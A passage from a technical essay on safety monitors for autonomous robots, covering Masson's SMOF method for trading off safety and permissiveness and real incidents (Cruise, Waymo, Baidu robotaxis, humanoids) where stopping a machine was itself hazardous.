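In practice, a person has to move the robot to permitted ground and restart it, but the model does not include that person. On the 4MOB's airfield, the operator would have to go out to the robot in the dark, and the monitor's guarantee would not apply again until the robot was back outside the margin.

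Simple permissiveness also gives engineers little idea of what they have given up. Masson points out that it does not distinguish a strategy that makes one state unreachable after an intervention from one that makes almost all states unreachable. The difference is easy to see on a diagram of a six-state model but may go unnoticed in a larger one.

A state can also count as reachable without being of any use. Under the accepted strategy, the robot does reach "near and moving", but only while it is being brought to a halt. Machin and colleagues have a stricter demand that would reveal this, called continuous reachability:

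AG(EF(*s* ∧ EG *s*))

A state *s* passes this test if, from every state the robot can reach, at least one path leads to *s* and the robot can then stay there indefinitely. "Near and moving" fails because the monitor stops the robot immediately, so the robot could never finish a task in that state.

### Is a robot near the zone malfunctioning?

Masson acknowledges that an irreversible stop "can seem drastic", but argues that if the nominal controller has brought the robot so close to a prohibited zone, "we can suspect a malfunction in the control channel", so it makes sense to stop the robot. This is a good argument when the planner has crashed or is following a bad route, because software that has just driven the robot towards a prohibited zone should not be trusted to steer it clear.

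The argument assumes that the robot really is near the zone and that a healthy controller would not have taken it there. The first assumption is built into the method, since Machin and colleagues treat the monitor's sensors as perfect and rely on redundancy and verification to make that true in practice. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the mission.

Whether a map error supports the argument or undermines it depends on which map is wrong. Suppose the operator loads the wrong map, but the monitor has its own correct record of the prohibited zones. The nominal controller plans a route through one of them, and the monitor stops the robot at the edge. The software may be working correctly, but the robot would follow the same route if the monitor released it, so it should stay stopped until someone corrects the map. If the monitor's own record is wrong, however, it may stop a properly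 working robot on permitted ground.

Position drift weakens the argument. With an error of up to half a metre, the threshold is 2.14 metres. A healthy robot may also appear half a metre closer to the zone than it is, so it must stay at least 2.64 metres away to be sure of never triggering the stop. Whether a stopped robot is probably faulty then depends on how often faults and drift each trigger the stop. Suppose a fault drives the robot into the margin once in 1,000 missions, while drift triggers the stop on a healthy robot once in 100. About ten out of every eleven stopped robots would then be healthy.

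Drift may also make the stop reversible. In the model, the distance can't change while the robot is stationary, but on a real robot the measured distance can. If a slow robot stops just inside the threshold, the next reading may place it just outside, and a monitor that followed the rule "if *d* = 1, stop" literally would release it. This is harmless as long as the error stays within half a metre, because a robot with a reading above 2.14 metres is still at least 1.64 metres away. With a larger error, the monitor could release a robot that was still in the margin. To make the stop as permanent as it is in the model, engineers would have to latch it until a person resets it.

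The argument fails if the robot has to work near the boundary. Suppose a row of runway lamps runs parallel to a prohibited zone and one metre from it. The robot has to drive along the row to measure the lamps, but the monitor would stop it before it reached the first one, even if the controller was following a correct route. The model doesn't include the robot's direction of travel, so the monitor treats a robot driving alongside the zone the same as one heading into it.

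Engineers can check for this before a mission by comparing the planned route with the zones. With the assumed position error, a healthy robot does not need to enter the margin if its route stays more than 2.64 metres from every zone, and Masson's defence of the irreversible stop is then convincing. If any lamp is closer than that to a zone, the monitor needs an intervention that keeps the robot out of the zone but still lets it move.

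## What to change when no rule is both safe and useful

When SMOF finds no acceptable strategy, either every strategy leaves some path to a catastrophic state, or a safe strategy exists but cuts the robot off from states it must be able to reach, as the forced stop does at the prohibited zone. According to Masson, engineers can change the monitor's observations, its interventions, the safety requirement or the permissiveness requirement. Changing the permissiveness requirement helps only when a safe strategy already exists, because it can't make an unsafe strategy safe.

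### A third laser scanner for the airport robot

To measure a lamp, the 4MOB has to come close enough to hit it, so under the collision rule it does its main job in warning states. Masson had not encountered this problem in earlier case studies. A robot close to its speed limit, for example, can slow down and still do its job.

The original design had two laser scanners low on the platform, which could detect an obstacle beside the robot but not measure its height. A lamp is at most 20 centimetres high and fits under the light sensor, but a pedestrian doesn't. A monitor that can't distinguish them has to keep the robot away from both, which prevents it from taking any measurements.

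The solution was a third scanner, mounted higher up on the support that carries the light sensor. If a low scanner detects something on that side and the high one doesn't, the obstacle is low. The monitor can then treat lamps differently from people and vehicles.

Adding a third scanner has drawbacks beyond its cost. If it fails and reports nothing, the monitor will mistake a pedestrian for a lamp, so the monitor also needs a way to detect that failure. Masson also had to assume that low obstacles never move, because otherwise no safe strategy would let the robot drive close to them. A small animal or the outstretched arm of someone who had fallen would break this assumption. A new observation also changes the model's states, so engineers have to rebuild the model. Masson sees no way to automate the choice of observations, because it depends on the robot and the available sensors.

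### Limiting turns instead of stopping

Even with the third scanner, the monitor would still halt the robot whenever a lamp came close if the forced stop were the only intervention. Masson and Sterela's engineers therefore designed a second intervention, which restricts right turns. The lamps are on the robot's right, so a robot that can't steer towards them can drive past without getting any closer. The design took several rounds of discussion because the intervention had to prevent collisions and Sterela had to be able to build it to a high standard of reliability.

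Masson first tested the idea on a simplified model with a single point obstacle. This model has 16 warning states, and SMOF found one strategy that was both safe and permissive. The strategy uses the forced stop in the 14 states where the obstacle is high or of unknown height. In the other two, the robot is moving with a low obstacle beside it, and the monitor restricts right turns. The monitor therefore intervenes throughout every measurement, even when nothing is wrong.

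A single point can't represent a wall, or a pedestrian and a lamp at the same time. Masson's second model divides the robot and its surroundings into five zones, any of which may be occupied. This is the model with 94 warning states on which the automatic search failed. The strategy that Masson wrote by hand and checked with NuSMV carries over the two rules from the smaller model:

- Stop if any zone contains a high obstacle or one of unknown height.
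- Restrict right turns if either of the two zones around the light sensor contains only low obstacles.

Sometimes both rules apply, for example when a pedestrian is in front of the robot and a lamp is beside it. Stopping alone would not protect the lamp, because the lamp may be closer than the braking distance and the robot could hit it by turning right while slowing down.

Writing the strategy by hand avoided the search, but it does not show whether a less restrictive strategy exists. The new intervention also has to be as trustworthy as the old one. Masson notes that, in general, this can mean adding actuators, making existing ones more reliable or writing new trusted software.

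### Blocking only motion towards a prohibited zone

A similar intervention would free the robot at the prohibited zone. Masson assumed that only the forced stop was available there, so the following derivation does not come from the thesis. It uses the six-state model with the stronger constraint, under which the distance range can't change during a step that ends with the robot stopped.

Suppose the monitor can prevent the robot from moving one range closer to the zone. In the notation of the model, the effect is next(*d*) ≠ *d* − 1, a form that Masson proposes for new interventions in general. The monitor applies it in both warning states, in place of the forced stop:

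| State | Next states with the forced stop | Next states with approach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Far, stopped | Far and stopped; far and moving; near and moving | The same |
| Far, moving | Far and stopped; far and moving; near and moving | The same |
| Near, stopped | Near and stopped | Near and stopped; near and moving; far and moving |
| Near, moving | Near and stopped | Near and stopped; near and moving; far and moving |

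Without a monitor, two of the model's 14 steps lead into the zone, one from each of the "near" states. The new intervention removes both, so a robot that starts far away can never enter it, and AG(¬catastrophic) holds.

For universal permissiveness, it is enough to find a loop that passes through all four non-catastrophic states. One such loop is:

far and stopped → far and moving → near and moving → near and stopped → far and moving → far and stopped

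The robot can follow this loop from any of the four states to any other, so AG(EF *s*) holds for each of them. "Near and moving" also meets the stricter condition of continuous reachability, because the robot can keep driving in the near range indefinitely, so the robot could measure a row of lamps beside the zone.

The model doesn't specify how a real monitor would block the approach. It treats the near range as a single band, so it allows the robot to move from 1.6 metres to 1 metre from the zone, as long as it doesn't enter. A monitor that forbade the robot from moving any closer inside the margin would be simpler, but could keep it from reaching lamps one metre away. A better monitor would lower the permitted approach speed as the distance shrank, as a control barrier function can.

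### What the new intervention has to trust

A forced stop works the same way whichever direction the robot faces. Blocking only movement toward the zone requires accurate data on the robot's direction of travel and the position of the zone's edge, as well as steering that responds correctly. If the heading estimate were off by 5 degrees, a robot that seemed to be driving parallel to the zone at 1.4 metres per second would approach it at 12 centimetres per second. It would cover the last metre in about eight seconds unless the distance measurement revealed the error.

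A steering fault is more serious. With the values assumed earlier, the 4MOB needs 1.40 metres to react and stop from top speed. If it were driving one metre from the zone at that speed and the steering turned it inwards, it would enter the zone before it could stop.

Driving more slowly near the zone would restore the forced stop as a backup. At 0.5 metres per second, the bound that Mitsch and colleagues proved requires the robot to brake 0.38 metres from the zone. A robot working one metre away would have more than enough room to stop, and its safety would depend on the brakes and on measurements of speed and distance. The robot would still need direction sensing and steering to work there, but a fault in either would lead it to stop instead of entering the zone.

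This design needs a smaller position error than the half metre assumed earlier, because the error counts twice, as in the example of position drift. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot could work one metre from the zone only if its position error stayed below about 31 centimetres. With an error of half a metre, it could not work there at any speed. A new intervention may therefore also require a better observation.

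A safety rule may also conflict with another rule. The monitor for the 4MOB's collision rule doesn't cover the area behind the robot, so Masson added rules against reversing and sharp turns. A robot that had stopped facing the zone would have to reverse or turn sharply to leave, so it would still be stuck. The six-state model has no variable for direction, so a check on that model would miss the problem. One remedy is to intervene early enough for a gentle turn. If the smallest permitted turning radius were 3 metres, a robot heading straight for the zone would need at least 3 metres to turn parallel to the zone's edge.

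Industrial machines already use interventions of this kind. CPA, a British trade association for plant hire, describes zoning systems that slow and restrict a tower crane to keep its hook out of a prohibited area, such as a railway. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists safety planes that limit where an arm's tool can go. The robot may reduce its speed or torque to stay within these limits. A crane or an arm on a fixed base has an advantage over the 4MOB because its controller can work out its position from the angles and lengths of its parts.

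Changing direction also takes time and space. WorkSafeBC, the workplace safety agency of British Columbia, reports an incident on a building site where both tower cranes had anti-collision systems. One operator realized that their crane had entered the area shared with the other crane and tried to reverse it. The crane slowed, but its jib hit the other crane's load line before the crane changed direction. An intervention that relies on turning or reversing needs a margin based on how long the machine actually takes to do so.

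### Loosening the safety rule

Engineers can also change what counts as catastrophic. The KUKA factory robot carries open-topped boxes, and parts may fall out if it tilts a box too far. In the first version of the rule, a gripped box must never tilt beyond a set angle. SMOF found no safe strategy for this rule because the monitor could only brake the arm's rotation, which would not stop the robot from closing an already tilted gripper on a box.

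The engineers changed the rule so that it applied only outside the storage area. Their industrial partner had told them that falling parts were less dangerous inside the storage area because they would not fall far. The change made a previously catastrophic state acceptable, but the monitor then had to detect whether the robot was in the storage area.

They later considered another intervention, a lock that prevents the gripper from closing. With the lock available, SMOF found a strategy for the original rule. The monitor brakes the arm's rotation when a held box approaches the limit, and locks the gripper when the arm is tilted too far to pick up a box safely. The lock added hardware or software that had to be trustworthy, but it removed the need to accept falling parts.

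Masson also outlined a method for suggesting such interventions automatically. It splits the ideal intervention described earlier into parts that each control one quantity, and an engineer reviews the results. There was no working tool yet, so Masson applied the method to the box rule by hand. This produced four interventions, from which SMOF built eight strategies. Two of the strategies remained after the engineer's review. One was the combination of brake and lock. The other opened the gripper whenever a held box approached the limit, so the robot dropped the box before it could tilt it too far. This satisfied the box rule but broke another rule against dropping boxes.

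A small change in wording can loosen a rule. Masson's communication rule forbids the 4MOB to move at all without a working connection. An earlier version, in LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela*, forbids only travelling a long distance without one. If that distance were 30 metres, the robot could keep driving at top speed through a 21-second interruption. But an operator clearing the runway might then have to search in the dark for a robot up to 30 metres from its last known position.

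*Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes* defines different safety rules for different tasks, so a robot could have a strict rule for one task and a looser one for another. The monitor would need to reliably identify which task the robot was doing, because a faulty nominal controller might report the wrong one.

### Requiring only the functions the robot needs

The last option is to keep the safety rule and ask for less permissiveness. Instead of requiring every non-catastrophic state to stay reachable, Masson's custom permissiveness starts from a list of the robot's functions. For each one, engineers write a condition *req* that describes the states in which the robot can perform it. The requirement is then:

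AG(EF *req*)

From every state the robot can reach, at least one path must lead to a state in which *req* is true. SMOF generates the formula, so engineers only have to write the condition.

The KUKA robot must not extend its arm while its platform is moving above a speed limit. If the monitor can only brake, it has to do so whenever the speed enters the margin below that limit, even with the arm folded. This is safe, but the platform can never exceed the limit, so the strategy fails the universal permissiveness requirement.

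With a second intervention that blocks the arm, SMOF finds a strategy that passes. The monitor brakes if the arm is extended and the speed is inside the margin. It blocks the arm if the arm is folded and the speed is inside the margin or above the limit. This lets the robot drive fast with its arm folded.

For custom permissiveness, Masson listed four functions: driving at cruising speed, driving slowly or standing still, folding the arm and extending it. Cruising speed is below the margin, so none of these functions requires the robot to exceed the limit. SMOF now accepts braking alone as well as the two-part strategy. Braking alone needs only one trusted intervention and never interrupts the arm's work. The robot can no longer drive fast with its arm folded, a capability Masson considered useless for its tasks.

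Custom permissiveness also helped with the box rule. In a more detailed model, Masson added the distance between the gripper's fingers as an observation. SMOF then found no strategy that met universal permissiveness, even with both the arm brake and the gripper lock, because an extra observation adds states and so more states have to stay reachable. When Masson required only that the robot be able to carry a box at a low angle, SMOF found a strategy that used both interventions.

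The conditions need careful wording because each formula requires only one reachable state. A strategy could satisfy "driving at cruising speed" and "arm extended" separately without allowing both together. If a task requires the robot to handle objects while moving, engineers have to write that combination as a separate function.

If SMOF still finds no rule that is both safe and useful, engineers can weaken the requirements for individual functions. They can change the condition, for example from cruising speed to a lower speed. They can replace AG(EF *req*) with EF *req*, which allows an intervention to end the function permanently. They can also remove the function from the list. For the prohibited zone, Masson weakened "move" to EF but kept the full requirement for "stop", and SMOF then accepted the irreversible stop.

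### Finding the intervention that blocks a function

To decide what to change, engineers need to know which intervention is causing the problem. Masson wrote a diagnosis tool that takes a safe strategy and checks each function separately. When the robot can lose a function, the tool examines every warning state *w* and the intervention *i* that the strategy uses there. It tests the formula:

EF(*w* ∧ *i*) → EF(*w* ∧ *i* ∧ EX(EF *req*))

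EX means "in at least one possible next state". If the robot can reach *w* with the intervention active, at least one way of doing so must still let it reach *req* afterwards. The test begins at the next state because a robot may still be performing a function when an intervention ends it. For example, a robot driving near the prohibited zone is still moving when the forced stop begins but can't move again afterwards.

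For the prohibited zone, the tool identifies the forced stop as the intervention that ends movement. It can also check individual states, and it finds that the KUKA robot with only brakes can't drive above the limit with its arm folded. The KUKA robot doesn't need to do this, so the loss matters less than the first robot's inability to drive, even though the two results look similar.

Masson also tested the tool on the large collision model, with braking as the only intervention. The robot could never move while a low obstacle was under its light sensor, which it has to do to measure a lamp. In total, 89 states failed universal permissiveness. The tool used z3, a program that solves and simplifies logical formulas, to condense the blocked paths into six statements. According to Masson, this diagnosis would have saved the engineers several rounds of modelling if they had had it when designing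 the right-turn restriction.

The tool needs a safe strategy to start from, so it can't help when none exists. When SMOF finds many safe strategies that aren't permissive enough, an engineer also has to choose which one to diagnose.

### Can designers define the problem away?

With custom permissiveness, a designer whose strategy blocks a function can drop that function from the requirements and run SMOF again. The run then counts as a success, although neither the robot nor the monitor has improved. Universal permissiveness is harder to manipulate because nobody chooses which states it covers. It also protects unplanned uses. If the factory later wanted the KUKA platform to cross an empty hall quickly with its arm folded, the braking-only monitor would prevent it.

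Masson uses custom requirements to make the loss of functions explicit. Simple permissiveness does not show what the robot has lost, but with custom permissiveness a configuration file gives each function a number: 0 if it must remain fully available, 1 if an intervention may end it permanently, and 2 if the designers have removed the requirement. For the prohibited zone, "move" has a 1 and "stop" has a 0, so a reviewer can see that the robot may never move again after an intervention and can ask whether that is acceptable.

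This works well for functions on the list, but the file won't show a function that was missing from the start. Masson acknowledges that how to identify the right functions is an open question, and suggests using system descriptions such as the UML diagrams from the hazard analysis. For the 4MOB, those diagrams include following the line of lamps and returning to base. If the list were based on them, a designer who wanted to accept the irreversible stop would have to record that the robot might not return to base.

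A mistake in the permissiveness requirement is also usually less serious than one in the safety rule. If designers forget a function, the robot may not be able to do part of its job, but AG(¬catastrophic) still applies. If they loosen the safety rule too far, the monitor may allow someone to be hurt. Masson therefore prefers to weaken permissiveness in most cases. This assumes the robot is harmless when it can no longer do its job.

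## When a stopped robot is not safe

The case for forced stops assumes that a robot does no harm once it stands still. In the six-state model of the prohibited zone, a stopped 4MOB outside the zone never counts as catastrophic, whatever else is happening on the airfield. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The robot can stop in time.
2. It stays stable once it has stopped.
3. It endangers nobody where it stands.
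4. The loss of its function harms nobody.
5. Stops on different machines are independent.

The last premise implies that few robots will ever be stopped at the same time, so engineers can assess a fleet one machine at a time. A proof that a monitor maintains its invariant usually establishes only the premise that the robot stops in time. The other premises concern the robot's body, its location, its task and the machines around it, and any of them can be false even when the monitor works as designed.

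### Stopping in time

A margin protects people only if the monitor detects the danger before it enters the margin. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and the impact threw the pedestrian in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before coming to a complete stop.

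NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road safety regulator, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. In five of them the car hit the pedestrian, each time after taking avoiding action. These figures don't give a success rate for braking, because nobody knows how many of the other conflicts would have ended in a collision without it.

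### Robots that fall over without power

A wheeled platform or an arm on a fixed base usually stays where it is when the power goes off, but a humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of an IEEE study group, points out that braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm but not necessarily for a humanoid, because the locked pose may be unstable.

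The humanoids in the study group's survey average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If the centre of mass is halfway up, a fall by a robot of this size releases up to about 530 joules. The same robot walking at 1 metre per second has only 33 joules of kinetic energy. Cutting its power to stop it walking would therefore cause a fall with up to 16 times the energy of the walking motion.

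Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit once had an external safety controller, and would fall if communication with the controller failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. With this stop, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

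Even with these changes, Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers. Its newest model, Digit 5, is meant to work near people without barriers. It watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. A lower robot has less far to fall, but it needs working joints, power and balance software to lower itself, so this kind of stop is more complicated than cutting the power.

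An aircraft in flight has no stopped state, so the F-16's monitor flies a recovery maneuver. When NASA's Safeguard cuts a drone's motors, the fall keeps the drone out of forbidden airspace but endangers anyone underneath.

### When a humanoid can stop safely

Even with a good stopping controller, a humanoid may be able to stop safely at one moment and not at the next. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define this as a probability. For a robot in state *x* when the stop begins,

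*V*(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches its stopped pose within *T*max, with no failure on the way)

Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and joints bent beyond their limits. A state counts as stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a threshold *α*. *V*(*x*) depends on both the robot and the stopping controller, so a better controller can make more states stoppable.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a Unitree G1 humanoid would reach a stable standing pose if stopped partway through a task. The robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. They sampled moments from the task and triggered the stop at each one in a simulator. The robot failed to reach a stable standing pose at about 28% of evenly spaced moments in the simulated task, and at about 35% of moments recorded on the real robot, where only the stop was simulated.

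Most of these failures were collisions rather than falls. The robot's feet typically stayed still, but its upper body hit something as it moved to the standing pose, because the stopping controller ignored the surroundings. Stopping was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and comparatively safe during steady walking. We can therefore infer little about humanoids in general from these percentages, but they show that a stop that works in an empty room can cause a collision when the robot is next to a cart.

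Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether the robot could stop safely. On runs of the real robot that were not used in training, it correctly classified 94% of the unsafe moments and 70% of the safe ones. A monitor could use these predictions to stop the robot before it entered a state where it could not stop safely. But the G1 has to reach into the cart to do its job, just as the 4MOB has to drive close to the lamps, so stopping early could make the task impossible. The researchers suggest a recovery controller that would bring the robot back to a state where it can stop safely, then stop it. Near the cart, for example, the controller might withdraw the arms before straightening the robot up.

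Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can satisfy SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability, because at its most cautious setting it recognized over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. This argument is too generous. As Prather and Keller explain, such grades are based on dangerous failures per hour and controls on design faults, and they suit balance poorly because whether a robot stays upright depends on its state and surroundings. In another of Sun and colleagues' simulations, the monitor recognized 75% of unsafe moments on a floor with more grip than usual, down from 89%. The robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it slowed, so its body tipped over them.

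### Standards for robots that balance

Most robot safety standards assume a fixed or statically stable base. Prather and Keller found one exception, an American standard for industrial mobile robots that doesn't exclude legged machines. However, it addresses tipping only when caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. Many standards also require that a stop create no new hazards, but a walking humanoid may need to take another step or swing its arms to stop without falling, and either movement could hit someone.

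ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which had reached committee draft by mid-2026. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

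Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in 2028. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports a different international standard for walking robots, which covers their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Good performance on a staircase is evidence of stability, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do when a monitor orders it to stop.

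The IEEE study group recommends first agreeing on stability measures and test methods, then using them to set safety limits, while companies continue to gain experience with humanoids around people. In one proposed test, engineers would push a standing robot on various surfaces and record the largest push it withstood and how long it took to recover. In another, they would knock the robot over and measure the impact forces and its final pose. The group also wants a stability measure that a robot can calculate while it works, so it can switch to a safer mode before it loses its balance.

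Prather and Keller describe one possible version of such a mode. The robot would have a zone around it with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its current motion. If a person entered the zone, the robot would put both feet on the ground, stop stepping and hold a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. The study group offers this as an example, not a finished requirement. It accepts that nobody can guarantee a humanoid will never fall, so it suggests measures such as soft contact points, airbags and a low centre of gravity to limit harm.

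### People trapped by a stopped machine

A stopped robot can keep hurting someone. If an arm pins a person against a wall and its brakes engage, the brakes keep the person pinned. The stop prevents the arm from pushing further, but somebody has to release the brakes or move the arm away. A monitor that latches the stop until a person resets it, as the 4MOB's might at a prohibited zone, could delay the rescue if the trapped person is the only one nearby.

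Letting the machine move again by itself can be worse. After the Cruise taxi stopped in October 2023, it tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. The California DMV found that it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before its final stop. The department concluded that the maneuver increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars commercially.

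Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In the recall, which NHTSA quotes, Cruise said its collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, particularly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said the car in the crash would have remained stationary with the update. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, from September 2024, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million because its first two reports on the crash had left out that the car dragged the pedestrian.

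*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes the dragging in a table of incidents involving stopping by autonomous vehicles. The official findings support the narrower conclusion that the first stop was better than what followed, and that the avoidable risk came from moving again without knowing where the pedestrian was. But a car with the updated software would still have left the pedestrian trapped until rescuers arrived, so staying still would have limited the harm without making the situation safe.

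### Stopping in somebody's way

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, and Sun and colleagues borrow it for their humanoid's standing pose. A car may reach this state by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on its hazard lights. Tandon and colleagues point out that the idea rests on the assumptions that less movement means less risk and that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

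After a 2026 shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital, an autonomous car reportedly stopped in the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. First responders had to steer the car out of the way. The car hit nobody, so a monitor that enforced only a collision rule would have recorded no violation.

Tandon and colleagues also describe autonomous cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024. Stopping was sensible, but some of the cars partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency has reported that autonomous cars repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, holding up buses, light rail and streetcars. Passive friendly safety, which requires a robot to leave approaching vehicles enough room to brake, would reduce the risk of a crash in these cases, but a stopped car could still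 block an ambulance.

### People who depend on the robot

When the 4MOB stops, the airfield loses part of a night's measurements, which the operator can usually finish later, but stopping a robot while it is helping someone can endanger that person. If Guiochet's robotic walker froze while a patient was halfway out of a chair, the patient would have to hold on or sit back down to avoid falling. Prather and Keller quote a standard for assisted-living robots, IEC 63310, under which some robots that help people move should be able to finish their intended tasks. A humanoid lifting someone out of bed would need to put the person down before stopping.

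Passengers depend on a robotaxi in the same way. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. One passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached customer service within seconds. The door opened normally, and the passenger got out.

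凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the Wuhan stoppage, describes other passengers who were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Neither the SOS button nor the phone in the car brought effective help, and traffic police eventually got them out. On such a road, passengers who can open the door may still have to choose between staying in a stationary car and stepping into traffic.

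### When a fleet stops at once

Suppose each of 100 robotaxis stands still in a traffic lane for 1% of its working time. If the stops are independent, one car is stationary on average, and the chance that ten or more are stationary at a given moment is about one in 13 million. If a shared fault causes the stops, all 100 can stop together. Each car is still stationary 1% of the time, so assessing one car at a time would not reveal the difference. Tandon and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.

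A larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Robotaxis from Waymo, which runs the largest service in the city, stopped in intersections and travel lanes. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company's explanation that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

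A power cut can leave many cars waiting for the same remote team. Suppose the team can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives five. If the power cut raises that to 15, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. Asking for confirmation is cautious for one car, but it makes every car depend on the same team. The 7,000 successful crossings show that the cars could often manage without help, but we can't tell how often they failed without knowing how many crossings were delayed.

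Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested other possible causes. The power cut might have disabled the wireless connection, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Images of the jams also showed Smith that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing one car could require moving another first. Software that treats each car separately may not be able to work out what order to move them in.

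The Wuhan failure was more sudden. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists 100 or more affected vehicles, while 凤凰网科技 estimates 80 to 100. Police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports that a car was hit from behind, and the Chinese commentary mentions several such collisions. China then suspended new robotaxi permits, and *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the country allowed them again in July.

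Officials in Wuhan promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. By early September, according to FintecDaily, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, although cars had been running again in outlying districts since August. In unofficial accounts, an industry insider thought a safety self-check had probably triggered the stops, while 凤凰网科技 says more definitely that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which set off a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot.

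It is therefore unknown whether a safety monitor stopped the cars in Wuhan. According to Waymo, its cars in San Francisco were waiting for an answer, which is different from a monitor overriding their driving software. Both events are still relevant to monitors, because a forced stop would leave a car in the same place.

If the explanation from 凤凰网科技 is right, Baidu's cars followed almost the same rule as the 4MOB, which must not move when communication is down. That rule suits one robot on a closed runway with an operator who can fetch it. But when a hundred taxis share a cloud service, one lost connection stops them all and makes each one an obstacle. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, instead requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without passing the problem to a remote worker.

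### A floor under the minimal risk condition

Smith argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard before it counts as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company can treat a stop almost anywhere, including the middle of an intersection, as the safe end of a trip. Smith had been pushing for this change to SAE J3016 for four years by the time of the San Francisco jams. The term may instead become "mitigated risk condition", which Smith considers a change for the worse.

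The floor would affect how companies classify their vehicles. Under J3016's levels of driving automation, a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it cannot continue, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better description.

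Because Smith's test compares a robotaxi with a human driver, it would allow the robotaxi to stop in its lane when it has no better place to stop, as a person would if their engine failed in a tunnel. A robotaxi that could have driven to the side of the road would still fail the test.

But a floor makes the monitor's job harder. A car needs only brakes to stop in its lane, but to reach the roadside it also needs steering and a reliable view of what is there. The Cruise taxi was trying to get out of traffic when it dragged the pedestrian. A floor would also apply to each vehicle separately, and a car that could normally reach the roadside may be blocked by other robotaxis. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley therefore also call for emergency plans, written with local officials, that cover lost communication, overloaded remote workers and blocked roads.

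### Is stopping still better than continuing blind?

Defenders of the forced stop can reply that it should be compared with letting the robot keep moving after something has gone wrong, when it may no longer know what is around it. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres every second, and if its sensors have failed, it risks a collision the whole way. A stationary car adds no speed of its own to a collision, and other drivers have a chance to see it and steer around it. The Cruise crash supports this reply, because the car misjudged what had happened and did further harm by moving. In Wuhan, dozens of cars stopped in traffic and police reported no injuries.

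This argument is convincing when a wheeled vehicle has lost its sensing or steering, but much weaker when it has lost only its connection to a remote worker. Waymo's cars were still crossing dark intersections during the power cut, so at least some of them had a better option than waiting in the lane. A car should leave the traffic lane if it can still sense its surroundings and steer; otherwise it should stop. A monitor that makes this choice has to diagnose the fault correctly, which adds another component that engineers must be able to trust. Tandon and colleagues recommend more human guidance for cars in trouble, but this needs a working connection and enough people to answer.

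A humanoid or an aircraft that has lost control can't simply stay where it is. Engineers therefore have to make the controller that brings it to rest as reliable as the brakes on a wheeled robot.

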